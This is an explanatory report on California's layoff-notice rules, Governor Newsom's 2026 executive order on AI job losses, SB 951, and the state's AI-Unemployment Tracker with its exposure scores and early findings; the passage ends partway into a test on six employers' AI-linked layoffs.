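# Early warning and layoff-notice rules for AI-driven job cuts under California Executive Order N-6-26

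## How did layoff notices work in California before the AI changes?

A layoff notice, or WARN notice, is the written warning that an employer must give workers and public officials before a large layoff, a closure or a long-distance relocation. In 2026 California began using these notices, along with unemployment data, to look for job losses from artificial intelligence (AI). On 21 May Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-6-26, which directs state agencies to build early-warning data on such losses and to recommend changes to the state's layoff-notice law. The order places no duty on private employers. In June the state launched the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, which sorts new claims for unemployment benefits by how far AI could do the lost job's tasks. On 30 September Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 (SB 951), which requires employers to say in a layoff notice when AI or other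 automation replaced the jobs.

SB 951 amends an older law but leaves most of it unchanged. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), a copy of the signed bill, keeps the existing size thresholds, 60-day notice period and list of recipients. An employer that did not have to send a layoff notice before therefore does not have to disclose anything about AI now.

### Why governments require notice

According to the US Department of Labor's regulations, in eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification*, the main reason for notice is to give workers time to adjust, find another job and perhaps retrain. Notice to the state lets officials arrange help before workers stop being paid. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, a primer for members of Congress, adds that notice lets local governments prepare for a change in their labor market. It also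 notes that the federal law, despite "retraining" in its title, neither authorizes nor funds any training.

Members of Congress first introduced bills on layoff notice in 1973 and debated the issue until 1988, when the *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (the federal WARN Act) became law without President Reagan's signature. California followed in 2002 with Assembly Bill 2957, which the California Department of Industrial Relations summarized as similar to the federal act but for employers with 75 or more employees. That state law, Cal-WARN, begins at section 1400 of the Labor Code. Many employers fall under both laws, but the federal notice period runs at the same time as any other that applies.

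### What triggers a notice

Cal-WARN attaches to a place more than to a company. Under the definitions in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, a covered establishment is an industrial or commercial facility, or part of one, that employs 75 or more people or did so at some point in the past 12 months. Three events there require notice:

- A **mass layoff** is the layoff of 50 or more employees within any 30-day period. "Layoff" means a separation for lack of funds or lack of work.
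- A **relocation** is the removal of all or substantially all of the establishment's operations to a place 100 miles or more away.
- A **termination** is the end, or near-end, of operations at the establishment. The word has nothing to do with firing one person.

Relocations and terminations have no minimum headcount. According to FindLaw, a special rule also applies when an employer moves a call center abroad, or moves units that handle at least 30 percent of its call volume.

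The federal act has only two triggers, a plant closing and a mass layoff, and both depend on counting "employment losses" at a single site. The table compares the two laws. In the federal column, "part-timers" follows the act's definition, which includes recently hired full-time staff.

| | Federal WARN Act | Cal-WARN |
|---|---|---|
| Employer size | 100 or more employees in the whole business, not counting part-timers; or 100 or more who together work at least 4,000 hours a week | 75 or more people at the establishment, now or in the past 12 months |
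| Layoffs | Within 30 days at one site: 50 or more employees who are at least 33% of the workforce, or 500 or more whatever the share; part-timers don't count | 50 or more employees within 30 days, whatever the share |
| Closures | Shutdown of a site, or of a facility or operating unit within it, with 50 or more losses, not counting part-timers | End or near-end of operations, with any number of losses |
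| Relocations | No separate trigger; a move matters if it causes a plant closing or mass layoff | A move of 100 miles or more, or of a call center abroad |
| Layoffs in stages | Smaller groups within 90 days add up, unless the employer shows separate causes | Only the 30-day count |
| Who counts as an employee | Excludes anyone who averages under 20 hours a week or has worked fewer than 6 of the past 12 months | Anyone employed for at least 6 of the past 12 months, full-time or part-time |
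| Length of notice | 60 days | 60 days |
| Recipients | Union representatives, or each worker who has none; the state's dislocated worker unit; the chief elected official of one local government | Each affected employee; the Employment Development Department (EDD); the local workforce board; the chief elected official of each city and county concerned |
| Exceptions to full notice | Company seeking capital or business (closings only); unforeseeable business circumstances; natural disaster | Company seeking capital or business (closings and relocations only, with state approval); physical calamity or act of war |
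| Other exclusions | Strikes and lockouts; temporary facilities and projects; certain transfer offers | Projects in three groups of industries; seasonal work |

California's threshold is 75 "persons", but the definition of "employee" requires six months of service, and FindLaw's *California's New Plant Shutdown/Mass Layoff Law* called the wording ambiguous. The state's guidance, in EDD's *Layoff Services WARN*, counts only people who have worked those six months. That reading helps employers with high turnover, but an agency's chart does not bind a court.

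Under federal law, an employer can notify a union instead of the individual workers it represents. California requires the employer to also notify every affected employee individually, according to CalChamber's *WARN Act Notice Content and Recipients*.

California also counts short layoffs. Under federal law, a layoff counts as an employment loss only if it lasts more than six months, though a deep cut in hours over six months also counts. In 2014 the shipbuilder NASSCO sent about 90 workers home for four or five weeks without 60 days' notice, and argued that this was a temporary furlough, not a mass layoff. The trial court disagreed and awarded the workers $211,405 in back pay and pension benefits, according to Proskauer's *International Bhd. of Boilermakers, et al. v. NASSCO Holdings Inc* (2018). The appeal court affirmed the judgment in 2017, but its opinion, in vLex's *Int'l Bhd. of Boilermakers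 v. Nassco Holdings Inc*, ties the result to "the particular circumstances of this case", so the ruling does not necessarily cover every short layoff.

Neither law covers ordinary government bodies. A 2026 bill would extend Cal-WARN to public agencies, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *AB 2530*, but an Assembly committee held the bill on 14 May (LegiScan, *CA AB2530*, 2026).

### The federal exceptions that California lacks

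The largest difference concerns surprise. Section 3(b) of the federal act allows shorter notice when the cuts result from business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably foresee 60 days ahead. The regulations give examples: a main client suddenly cancels a major contract, a supplier's workers strike, the economy drops without warning. California's notice duty is in section 1401 of the Labor Code, and neither that section, as FindLaw prints it, nor the separate exception in section 1402.5 has anything equivalent. The state did borrow the federal exception once. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's handbook, describes the March 2020 executive order that opened it to California employers during the pandemic, and EDD's *FAQs WARN* dates the end of that suspension to 1 July 2021. (A company that plans to replace staff with software would have trouble using the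 exception even federally, because the regulations look for a sudden event outside the employer's control.)

Other federal exclusions are missing too, or much narrower:

- Section 4 of the federal act exempts strikes, and lockouts that are not a way around the law. Sections 1400.5, 1401 and 1402.5 of the Labor Code contain no such exemption. An employer might still argue that a lockout is not a separation "for lack of funds or lack of work".
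- Under section 2(b), a worker has not suffered an employment loss in a relocation or consolidation if the employer offers a transfer within commuting distance with no more than a six-month break, or if the worker accepts a transfer farther away. The California sections make no allowance for transfer offers.
- The federal exemption for temporary projects covers any industry. California's covers only broadcasting, motion pictures, and a group made up of construction, drilling, logging and mining. It does exclude workers who took a job knowing it was seasonal.

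Federal and California law share two exceptions but apply them differently. One is for a failing company that is seeking a loan or a big order and may fear that a public notice would scare off the lender. Under federal law, the company may shorten the notice of a closing and defend that choice later if someone sues. In California, under section 1402.5 in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the employer needs a finding by "the department" and must give it records and an affidavit signed under penalty of perjury. Guidance differs on which department this is. EDD's chart names the Department of Industrial Relations, while Seyfarth Shaw's handbook has employers submit the papers to EDD. Neither law offers this exception for a mass layoff.

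California is arguably more lenient than the federal act on disasters. Section 1401 removes the notice requirement when a physical calamity or act of war makes the cuts necessary. The federal regulations still require employers to give as much notice as is practicable after a natural disaster, even if the notice comes after the job losses.

### What the notice contained and where it went

California adopts the federal list of what a layoff notice must contain and adds to it. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), a notice to officials gives the site's address, a company contact, whether the cuts are permanent or temporary, whether the whole plant will close, and the separation dates. It also lists the affected job titles with the number of workers in each, any unions, and whether senior workers may "bump" junior ones out of their jobs. Employers may instead send officials a shorter federal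 notice with only the site, the contact, the first separation date and the number of affected workers, if they keep the rest on file for officials. EDD's checklist for employers includes job titles, which help show what kinds of work are disappearing.

Senate Bill 617 added more from 1 January 2026. It began with the workforce board of Alameda County, which in early 2025 found recurring gaps in the letters it received, according to the Alameda County Social Services Agency's *SB 617 Press Release September 2025* (2025). The gaps made it harder to reach employers in time. The bill passed 36–0 in the Senate and 77–0 in the Assembly, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 617* (2025) lists no opponents. EDD's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026) told employers what to add:

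- whether they plan to coordinate services for the workers through the local workforce board, through another organization, or not at all;
- the board's email address and telephone number, with a standard description of its services;
- a description of CalFresh, the state's food assistance program, with its helpline and website;
- an email address and telephone number for the employer.

An employer that chooses to coordinate services must arrange them within 30 days of the notice. It remains free to choose "not at all".

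The employer emails the notice to EDD, the department that pays unemployment benefits and collects data on the job market. After EDD processes it, the local workforce area contacts the employer to organize "rapid response," which means help with job searches, offers of training and an explanation of unemployment insurance. California has more than 40 of these areas, each with its own board that oversees the career centers where laid-off workers go for help. Business members lead the boards, which also have seats for unions, community groups, local government and education.

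Workers, unions and local governments can sue under Cal-WARN for back pay and civil penalties, and the Labor Commissioner, an official in the Department of Industrial Relations, can investigate. EDD does not enforce the law. EDD and the Department of Industrial Relations both belong to the Labor and Workforce Development Agency (the Labor Agency), according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026). The order directs this cabinet-level agency to recommend changes to Cal-WARN, but employers do not send it notices.

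EDD publishes layoff notices in a WARN Report every Tuesday and Thursday, except on holidays, and keeps annual reports back to July 2014 on its website. However, a list of notices is not a count of layoffs. In a 2003 study described by the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, collected 5,349 notices from the states and could match only 717 of them, or 13 percent, to a mass layoff or closing in federal statistics. It also found 1,257 events that seemed to require a notice but had none on file. These figures are national and old, and differences in definitions may explain some of the mismatch, but errors in both directions make the notices a weak basis for an early-warning system.

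### Three cases

In each hypothetical case, the employer has well over 100 full-time employees, each site has at least 75 people, everyone who loses a job has worked there for more than a year, and the cuts are permanent.

If an employer lays off 60 people within 30 days at a site of 300, California requires notice because 60 is more than 50, regardless of the share of the workforce. Federal law generally does not, because 60 is only 20 percent of the workforce and the 33 percent test would require 99 layoffs. The federal answer changes if the 60 people made up a whole operating unit, which the regulations define as a distinct product, operation or "specific work function" at the site. Shutting down an operating unit with 50 or more job losses is a plant closing, which has no percentage test. So a company that spreads the 60 layoffs across several departments may owe no federal notice, while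 one that eliminates its entire customer-support team of 60 probably does. Automation could well lead companies to cut whole teams in this way.

**If an employer lays off 45 people at each of two separate sites**, neither federal law nor Cal-WARN requires notice, even though 90 people lose their jobs. The Congressional Research Service says federal law does not add up losses across sites, and Cal-WARN applies its threshold of 50 layoffs "at a covered establishment". However, federal regulations may treat nearby buildings as one site if they serve the same purpose and share staff and equipment. And if the employer closes either site altogether, California requires notice however few people remain there, while the federal threshold for a closing is still 50 job losses.

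If an employer lays off 40 people at one site in March and another 40 in May, Cal-WARN requires no notice, but federal law may require it. Cal-WARN applies to layoffs of 50 or more within 30 days, and even 31 March and 1 May are too far apart to be counted together. The federal period is 90 days, so layoffs on 15 March and 15 May would add up to 80. The employer would owe notice if those 80 made up at least 33 percent of the site's workforce, which is the case at sites with up to about 240 employees. Seyfarth Shaw's comparison of the two laws also shows the 90-day test only under federal law.

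Under federal law, the employer can avoid having the two rounds counted together by showing that they had "separate and distinct" causes. That would be hard for a company that introduced one AI system in two steps. The company may also learn too late that it owed notice, because each group is entitled to its own 60 days. If it decides on the May round in early March, it has already missed the deadline for notifying the first 40 workers.

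### The missing reason

Employers did not have to say why they were cutting jobs in any of these cases. The federal regulations require a reason only when an employer shortens the notice period or postpones the layoffs, and that reason explains the change in timing. As of January 2026, Section 1401, including the SB 617 additions, required the notice to include a food-assistance helpline but not the cause of the layoffs, and EDD's checklist did not ask for a cause either. A company that replaced 60 support agents with a chatbot could lawfully file the same notice, with the same job titles and dates, as one that cut those jobs after losing its biggest client.

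## What does Executive Order N-6-26 tell state agencies to do?

Newsom's order of 21 May 2026 did not change what such a company had to file. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) has 14 numbered items. Thirteen are instructions to state bodies, and one contains requests to colleges and universities. Four of the 14 concern early warning of job losses. The order sets its first deadlines in days, so the dates below are counted from 21 May.

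| Item | Who must act | What they must produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labor Agency, Department of Finance, and GO-Biz, the governor's business development office | A review of research on how technology affects work, with best practice on early warning signals | 19 August 2026 (90 days) |
| 2 | Labor Agency | Recommendations for changing Cal-WARN | 17 November 2026 (180 days) |
| 6 | EDD | A summary of what businesses report about technology's role in hiring and staffing | Twice a year through 2027 |
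| 7 | EDD | A dashboard of AI's effects on employment, built on unemployment insurance data | 19 August 2026 (90 days) |

The other items cover severance pay, work sharing (shorter hours in place of layoffs), training, union bargaining over new technology, worker ownership of companies and the use of AI for the public good. The governor's press release, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), also mentions "universal basic capital", the idea of giving everyone a stake in the economy's assets. The order does not use that phrase.

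### The research review

Under Item 1, the three bodies must review existing academic work on AI's effect on California's labor market and on whether some demographic groups are likely to suffer more than others. Item 1 does not call for new measurement.

The early-warning part is the least binding. The order says the agencies "shall" give the governor a review, but only that the review "should" include best practice on warning signals "to the extent practicable". They could comply even if they found no reliable signals. The press release promises consultation with labor, industry and academic experts. Item 1 of the order lists academic and industry partners and other state agencies, but not unions.

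The Daily Journal's *Newsom AI order puts employers on notice* (2026) describes the review as material for the policy recommendations due three months later. The timetable allows for that, and the Labor Agency works on both, but the order does not link the Cal-WARN recommendations to the research findings.

### The review of the layoff-notice law

Item 2, a single sentence, tells the Labor Agency to recommend changes that would make Cal-WARN "responsive to, and effectively provides early warning data on, emerging industry trends". The grammar is awkward, but the press release confirms that Cal-WARN itself, not just the recommendations, should respond to these trends and provide early warning data on them.

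The sentence does not mention AI, a longer notice period, lower thresholds or any duty to give a reason for a layoff. AI is clearly one of the "emerging industry trends", since the order's preamble is mostly about AI, but the phrase would also cover warehouses moving out of state.

Item 2 also departs from the main purpose of layoff notices, which is to give workers time. It calls for data, which is more useful to officials. The Labor Agency could satisfy it without giving workers any more time, by recommending a standard electronic form with a code for each occupation so that EDD could add up notices across employers. The wording would also allow the agency to recommend 90 days' notice or a threshold of 25 layoffs.

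The sentence is less specific than many readers took it to be. StateScoop's *California Gov. Newsom signs executive order to prepare workforce for AI disruption* (2026) reported that the aim was to strengthen warnings for workers affected by automation. Joy Rosenquist of the employers' law firm Littler Mendelson told the Daily Journal that the review could lead to earlier notice, broader triggers and more detail about AI's role. Newsom had not asked for any of these changes, though they were reasonable forecasts of what the Labor Agency might propose.

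### Business feedback and the dashboard

Item 6 requires EDD to add a summary of business feedback to its monthly *California Labor Market Review*. The feedback covers how "technological adoption" affects "hiring or workforce decisions", which include more than layoffs. The summary could therefore show changes that layoff notices and unemployment claims miss, such as when a company stops recruiting junior programmers but lays nobody off.

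However, the order does not tell EDD how to collect the feedback or how many businesses to ask, and it does not oblige any business to answer. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) lists the item as "requiring biannual employer reporting", which overstates it: EDD has to report, and employers don't. The firm is on firmer ground when it warns that such data could prepare the way for regulation. It points to a 2020 law that made larger California employers send the state pay data, which legislators extended two years later to require pay ranges in job advertisements. (That example began with a compulsory report, though, and item 6 does not.)

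The tracker originates in Item 7, which gives EDD 90 days to launch a dashboard "showing AI's impacts on employment across various sectors". EDD chooses the method and decides whether to consult leading AI companies that have published related data. The wording rests on the assumption that unemployment insurance data can show AI's impact, and it includes no test for deciding whether a job loss counts as an AI impact.

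### Who receives the results

The research review and the Cal-WARN recommendations go to the governor, and the order does not require anyone to publish them or send them to the Legislature. Its closing call for "widespread publicity" applies to the order itself. The business feedback goes into a regular EDD publication.

SB 951, the layoff-notice bill then before the Legislature, took a more open approach. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, its May version would have required EDD to post employers' notices online and send quarterly summaries to the labor and budget committees of both houses.

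### What legal force the order has

Newsom could give these instructions because the agencies work for him. The governor holds the state's "supreme executive power" and must supervise all executive officers, according to the California State Assembly's *The Executive Branch* (2016). Article V of the state constitution also lets the governor require agencies to "furnish information relating to their duties" (Justia, *California Constitution*). A research review or a set of recommendations fits that description well. The secretary of the Labor Agency answers directly to the governor for the agency's departments, including EDD (Justia, *CA Govt Code § 12850*, 2024).

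An ordinary executive order cannot lower Cal-WARN's threshold of 50 layoffs or add a question about AI to the notice, because Cal-WARN is a statute. Under article IV, in Counsel Stack's *California Constitution*, the Legislature can make law only by statute and can enact a statute only by passing a bill. A governor can propose changes and can sign or veto the resulting bill.

Emergencies are an exception. In March 2020, during the pandemic, the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-31-20* (2020) relaxed Cal-WARN and changed the contents of some layoff notices. Employers that used the order had to explain why their notice was short and add a statement about unemployment insurance.

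That order relied on the state's Emergency Services Act, after Newsom had proclaimed a state of emergency. *Newsom v. Superior Court of Sutter County* (2021), a California Court of Appeal decision about election rules, held that the act lets a governor issue orders of a legislative kind during an emergency. The court considered it an important safeguard that such orders lapse when the emergency ends and that the Legislature can end the emergency at any time. The 2026 order proclaims no emergency and cites no emergency power.

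The law firm Akin concludes in *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026) that the order "does not have the force of law". Elena Baca, who advises employers at the law firm Paul Hastings, told the Daily Journal that private employers did not need to do anything immediately. The order carries more weight inside the state government, because an agency secretary who ignored it would have to answer to the governor.

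The order's last paragraph says that it creates no right or benefit enforceable in court against the state, its officers or "any other person". If the Labor Agency missed the November deadline, a laid-off worker could not use the order to sue for the recommendations, and a union could not base a claim against an employer on it. The clause is routine, and the 2020 order ends with the same one. Workers keep their existing right to sue under Cal-WARN.

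Enforcement therefore depends on the governor. Newsom took office in 2019 and may serve only two four-year terms, so he leaves in January 2027. The business feedback is due to continue for most of a year after that, unless his successor withdraws the order.

The timing is more awkward for item 2, the Cal-WARN recommendations, which were due eleven weeks after the Legislature's 31 August deadline for passing bills in 2026. Unless Newsom called a special session, a bill based on the recommendations would have to start in a new Legislature and would probably reach a new governor.

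### The setting in May 2026

Newsom signed the order during a run of layoffs at technology companies. The day before, Meta had laid off 8,000 workers, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited AI in a memo to staff, according to CalMatters' *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways to ease the pain* (2026). Cisco and the payments company Block had also cited AI after cutting thousands of jobs. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, seven in ten Americans thought AI would make it harder to find work, according to the Miami Herald's *California Calls For Workers, Businesses To Prepare For 'Economic Disruption'* (2026).

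The companies linked layoffs to AI in different ways. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives examples from earlier in the year in its July analysis of SB 951. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, tied a 40 percent staff cut to AI tools that let smaller teams do the work. Oracle cut about 30,000 jobs worldwide to help pay for AI infrastructure, which need not mean that software took over the work. Newsom's order does not distinguish between these cases. Its preamble names no layoffs and refers only to "potential" disruption.

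Unions had been pressing Newsom since the winter. On 4 February, Liz Shuler, president of the national union federation AFL-CIO, and Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, held a press conference in Sacramento with the heads of four state labor federations. They told Newsom to deal with AI's effect on workers if he wanted to be president, according to San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*. The California federation's demands included advance notice of AI-related job cuts. CalMatters reported that the leaders pledged to withhold support for a 2028 campaign if he didn't act. They also objected to his 2025 veto of a bill to stop employers from firing or disciplining people solely on an automated system's decision. The state Senate passed a revised version on 19 May, two days before he signed the order.

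Gonzalez welcomed Newsom's acknowledgment of the danger but told CalMatters that "it's not enough to just study the issue". She also objected, in the Daily Journal, that the order assumed catastrophic job losses that legislators could still prevent. She said about 21 bills then before them would help by keeping AI out of certain kinds of work. In June Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, called the order "just more research", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). The Assembly committee made a similar but milder criticism, that the order commissioned several studies but did not empower workers to deal with AI at work.

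The criticism is correct about the order's legal effect. But the unions' own bill, SB 951, also started from a lack of information. Its author, Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, argued that policymakers lacked reliable data on how many jobs AI was eliminating. The bill, sponsored by the California federation, would compel employers to report the cause of their layoffs, while Newsom told agencies to use research, unemployment records and information that businesses volunteered.

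Reyes introduced the bill on 2 February, and the Senate passed it by 28 votes to 9 on 20 May, the day before Newsom signed the order, according to LegiScan. The version the Senate passed required 60 days' notice when AI or other automation alone caused layoffs of 25 or more workers within 30 days. (Reed Smith gives the notice period as 90 days, but the Senate's analysis of the same version gives 60.) The bill also required employers to tell EDD when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

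Reed Smith predicted that SB 951 could become law before the Labor Agency finished its review. Newsom signed a narrower version of the bill on 30 September, seven weeks before the agency's recommendations were due.

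## How does California's tracker of unemployment claims look for AI job losses?

On 25 June 2026, EDD and the California Policy Lab, a nonpartisan research center at the University of California, launched the California AI-Unemployment Tracker. This is the dashboard that item 7 of the order called for, and it was ready almost two months early. No other state had such a tool, according to the lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026).

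Employers don't have to report anything new for the tracker. People who apply for unemployment benefits tell EDD what job they lost. Researchers at the Lab then score that job by how much of its work AI could do, or by how much people already use AI for it. If AI were putting many people out of work, claims from high-scoring jobs should rise faster than claims from low-scoring ones. EDD can publish this comparison two or three weeks after a month ends, but it covers only people who have already lost their jobs.

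### From a claim to a monthly count

The tracker uses initial claims, which are applications to start or reopen unemployment benefits. Applicants must have lost their job through no fault of their own and have earned enough beforehand to qualify. The California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* counts both new claims and "additional" claims. Someone files an additional claim after going back to work, skipping at least one week of benefits, and then needing them again within the same benefit year. The same person can therefore appear in the count more than once.

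The method has four steps:

1. The claimant picks an occupation from a drop-down menu to describe the lost job. Nobody verifies the choice.
2. The researchers give the claim two exposure scores, one "potential" and one "observed", based on that occupation.
3. They sort the claim into a high, moderate or low group on each score.
4. EDD and the Lab publish the number of claims in each group every month, with breakdowns by age, education, gender, industry, race and ethnicity, and region.

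The table gives the cut-offs between the groups.

| | Potential score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| High exposure | 0.49 or above | 0.107 or above |
| Moderate exposure | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.011 to 0.106 |
| Low exposure | Below 0.12 | Below 0.011 |

According to California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026), "high" is meant to cover the top quarter of occupations by score, "low" the bottom quarter, and "moderate" the rest. The high group holds more than a quarter of all claims, which is possible because the tracker ranks occupations rather than claimants.

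### The potential score: what AI could do

The potential score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. It covers 19,265 work tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. For each task, the researchers assessed whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise.

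An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance. The technical appendix to the tracker's main report gives a made-up example of a casino cage worker with three equally important tasks: recording sales (scored 1), executing sales (0.5) and logging phone calls (0). The average is 0.5, just enough to put the occupation in the high group.

According to the Lab's FAQ, a score of 0.5 means that AI could affect about half of a job's tasks. This is only roughly right, because a job would also score 0.5 if AI could speed up all of its tasks, but only with extra software.

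The tracker's exposure score does not separate jobs that AI might replace from jobs that it might make easier, because Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure to include both. They also warned that their labels were subjective and that the labelers came from a narrow range of occupations. Human labels matched GPT-4's 65.6 percent of the time under the weighting that the tracker uses. The labels date from 2023, and AI can now do far more than the models that the labelers had in mind, so some tasks marked 0 would surely score higher today.

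### The observed score: what people used Claude for

The second score comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, matched one million Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to the most relevant O\*NET tasks. The tracker's researchers add up the share of conversations matched to each occupation's tasks, dividing a task's share equally when several occupations have it.

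The observed score is therefore an occupation's share of all Claude use, so if everyone used Claude twice as much for the same mix of tasks, no score would change. The scores are very small because hundreds of occupations share the total. Computer programmers have one of the larger scores, at 6.16 percent. The cut-off of 0.107 must mean 0.107 percent, because programmers would miss it if it meant 10.7 percent. An occupation thus counts as highly exposed once its tasks make up about a thousandth of Claude use.

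The data behind the score don't show how often workers use Claude for their occupation's tasks, although EDD and the Lab describe the score that way. Handa and colleagues point out that someone who asks Claude about nutrition may be a dietitian or may just want to eat better, and either conversation counts toward dietitians' work. Their data also leave out business customers. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 37.2 percent of the conversations, so the score reflects who Claude's customers were as well as what AI can do. Handa and colleagues classed 57 percent of conversations as Claude helping a person with a task and 43 percent as the person handing the task over to Claude.

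The potential and observed exposure scores often agree, with a correlation of 0.55 across occupations, but for some occupations they differ widely. In the technical appendix by Hyman and colleagues, telephone operators have a potential score of 89.5 percent and an observed score of zero. On their own, they would be in the high group for potential exposure and the low group for observed exposure. Proofreaders have a potential score of 97.5 percent and an observed score of 0.04 percent, which counts as moderate observed exposure.

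### One software developer's claim

Suppose a software company lays off a 30-year-old developer who has a bachelor's degree and lives in San Jose. She applies for benefits on 13 October 2026 and picks the closest job title on EDD's menu.

Her claim gets the average score for her group of occupations on EDD's menu, rather than a score for software developers alone. The researchers use group averages because the menu follows the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, while the scores follow a different, more detailed federal classification. They weight each detailed occupation's score by how many Californians worked in it in May 2021. EDD and the Lab name software developers as an example of high exposure. Computer programmers, a closely related job, score 95 percent on the potential measure and far above the cut-off on the observed one.

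The averaging works less well for groups that mix dissimilar occupations. "Computing and Account-Recording Occupations", for example, includes bookkeepers (potential score 0.802), umpires and referees (0.313), and stock clerks (0.182). The group's average is 0.533, so everyone who picks a job title in it counts as highly exposed, including stock clerks, whose own score would put them near the bottom of the moderate range.

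The developer's claim adds one to October's high-exposure count on both measures. The charts show three-month averages, so it adds a third of a claim to each of the averages for October, November and December. It also counts toward the figures for people with bachelor's degrees, her age group, her employer's industry and the Bay-Peninsula Region (San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara and San Benito counties). The region depends on where she lives, not where she worked. If she lived in Oakland, her claim would count toward the East Bay Region, which is outside the "Bay Area" in the Lab's findings.

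A laid-off worker's unemployment claim does not show whether AI cost her the job, just as layoff notices did not before SB 951. She also might never apply. Benefits replace up to half of earlier pay, but no more than $450 a week, which is little for most software developers.

### No statewide surge by May 2026

The Lab published its first results at the launch, in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) examined claims from January 2019 to May 2026, excluding the pandemic surge between March 2020 and January 2022. They looked for a change after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Claims from the high, moderate and low groups rose and fell roughly in parallel throughout, on both measures.

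On the potential measure, high-exposure jobs' share of claims rose from 27.8 percent in 2017–19 to 30.3 percent in 2023–25, but the increase was not statistically significant. The moderate group's share fell from 41.0 to 39.6 percent and the low group's from 31.1 to 30.2 percent.

Still, a fair number of additional people could file claims without causing a "surge." If the roughly 50,000 high-exposure claims a month are 30 percent of the total, a change of 2.5 percentage points in that share is about 4,000 claims a month. A change of that size would not stand out on the statewide chart, though AI need not be the reason for any of those claims.

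The age of the observed score does not seem to explain the result. Hyman and colleagues repeated the analysis with a March 2026 version of Anthropic's measure, which includes business use of Claude, and again found no break in the trend for any group.

### Graduates, the Bay Area and technology

The authors did find increases in three overlapping groups.

**Graduates in exposed jobs.** Among people with a bachelor's degree, high-exposure claims rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They were still at about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from graduates in low-exposure jobs rose less and fluctuated more. (The launch announcement attributes the same figures to people with master's degrees and doctorates. The report's version fits its other data better: bachelor's graduates filed 32.3 percent of high-exposure claims, or around 16,000 out of 50,000, while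 people with higher degrees filed 13.7 percent.)

Part of the jump to July 2023 was probably seasonal. High-exposure claims also rose in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the authors consider both summer increases normal for the time of year. The later figure of 16,000 is about 23 percent above the November 2022 level, a much smaller increase than the one to the July 2023 peak.

High-exposure claims from the Bay-Peninsula Region rose by more than 50 percent after ChatGPT's release and, relative to November 2022, stayed higher than in the rest of the state. However, the average exposure score of Bay Area claimants had started to climb several months before the release. The researchers accept that this early rise may reflect technology trends that had little to do with AI.

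High-exposure claims rose sharply in 2023 in Information and in Professional Services, which includes many software developers. They stayed high in Professional Services, but the California Policy Lab reported at the launch that claims in Information had fallen back to their earlier level. Finance and insurance has the largest share of claims from exposed jobs of any sector, yet the report's evidence of a rise comes from the technology sectors. That pattern would be odd if exposure to AI alone were driving layoffs.

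In the technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues measure the gap between two groups by setting each group's November 2022 claims to 100 and subtracting one group's index from the other's in every later month. If high-exposure graduates were at 130 and low-exposure graduates at 110, the gap would be 20 points. Because each group has only one number per month, the calculation gives no margin of error, and they call it an accounting exercise, not an estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

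For graduates, the gap between high- and low-exposure claims grew after ChatGPT's release, but the two groups were already following different trends. The researchers consider the Bay Area comparison some of their strongest evidence because high-exposure claims there and in the rest of California had not been diverging before the release. This makes long-running trends a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a slump in the technology industry, which would also have hit exposed workers harder in the Bay Area than elsewhere.

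### Pandemic hiring as a rival explanation

In Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026), Jeffrey Wenger, a senior economist at the research organization RAND, warned policymakers against drawing strong links between AI and particular outcomes. He said that technology companies hired rapidly during the pandemic's remote-work boom, then cut jobs in the same occupations, sectors and places where AI's effects would be expected first. He also noted that the country was still recovering from the pandemic when claims jumped.

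Hyman and colleagues largely agree about 2023, writing that the first rise in claims "likely reflects broader post-pandemic labor market dynamics". But they argue that companies should have finished undoing their pandemic hiring by 2025 or 2026, which makes the persistently high claims harder to explain that way.

That reply is reasonable, but it weakens only one alternative explanation. The report also lists high interest rates and general economic conditions. Job cuts that pay for AI infrastructure, like Oracle's, are another possibility. The report goes further than its data allow when it states that continued high exposure among Bay Area claimants indicates that AI-related developments "have played a role". Its limitations section is more careful and says that nobody can attribute the pattern to AI without knowing which companies adopted the technology. Ben Hyman, the lead author, told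 Route Fifty that the findings were "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response".

### The test on six employers

The Lab also checked whether layoffs that companies blamed on AI appear in unemployment claims. The researchers chose six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs, with cuts between March 2024 and April 2025. They read company statements and press coverage to exclude cases that looked like ordinary cost-cutting. They then took the planned layoff dates from the employers' layoff notices and counted claims from former employees in the ten weeks before and after.

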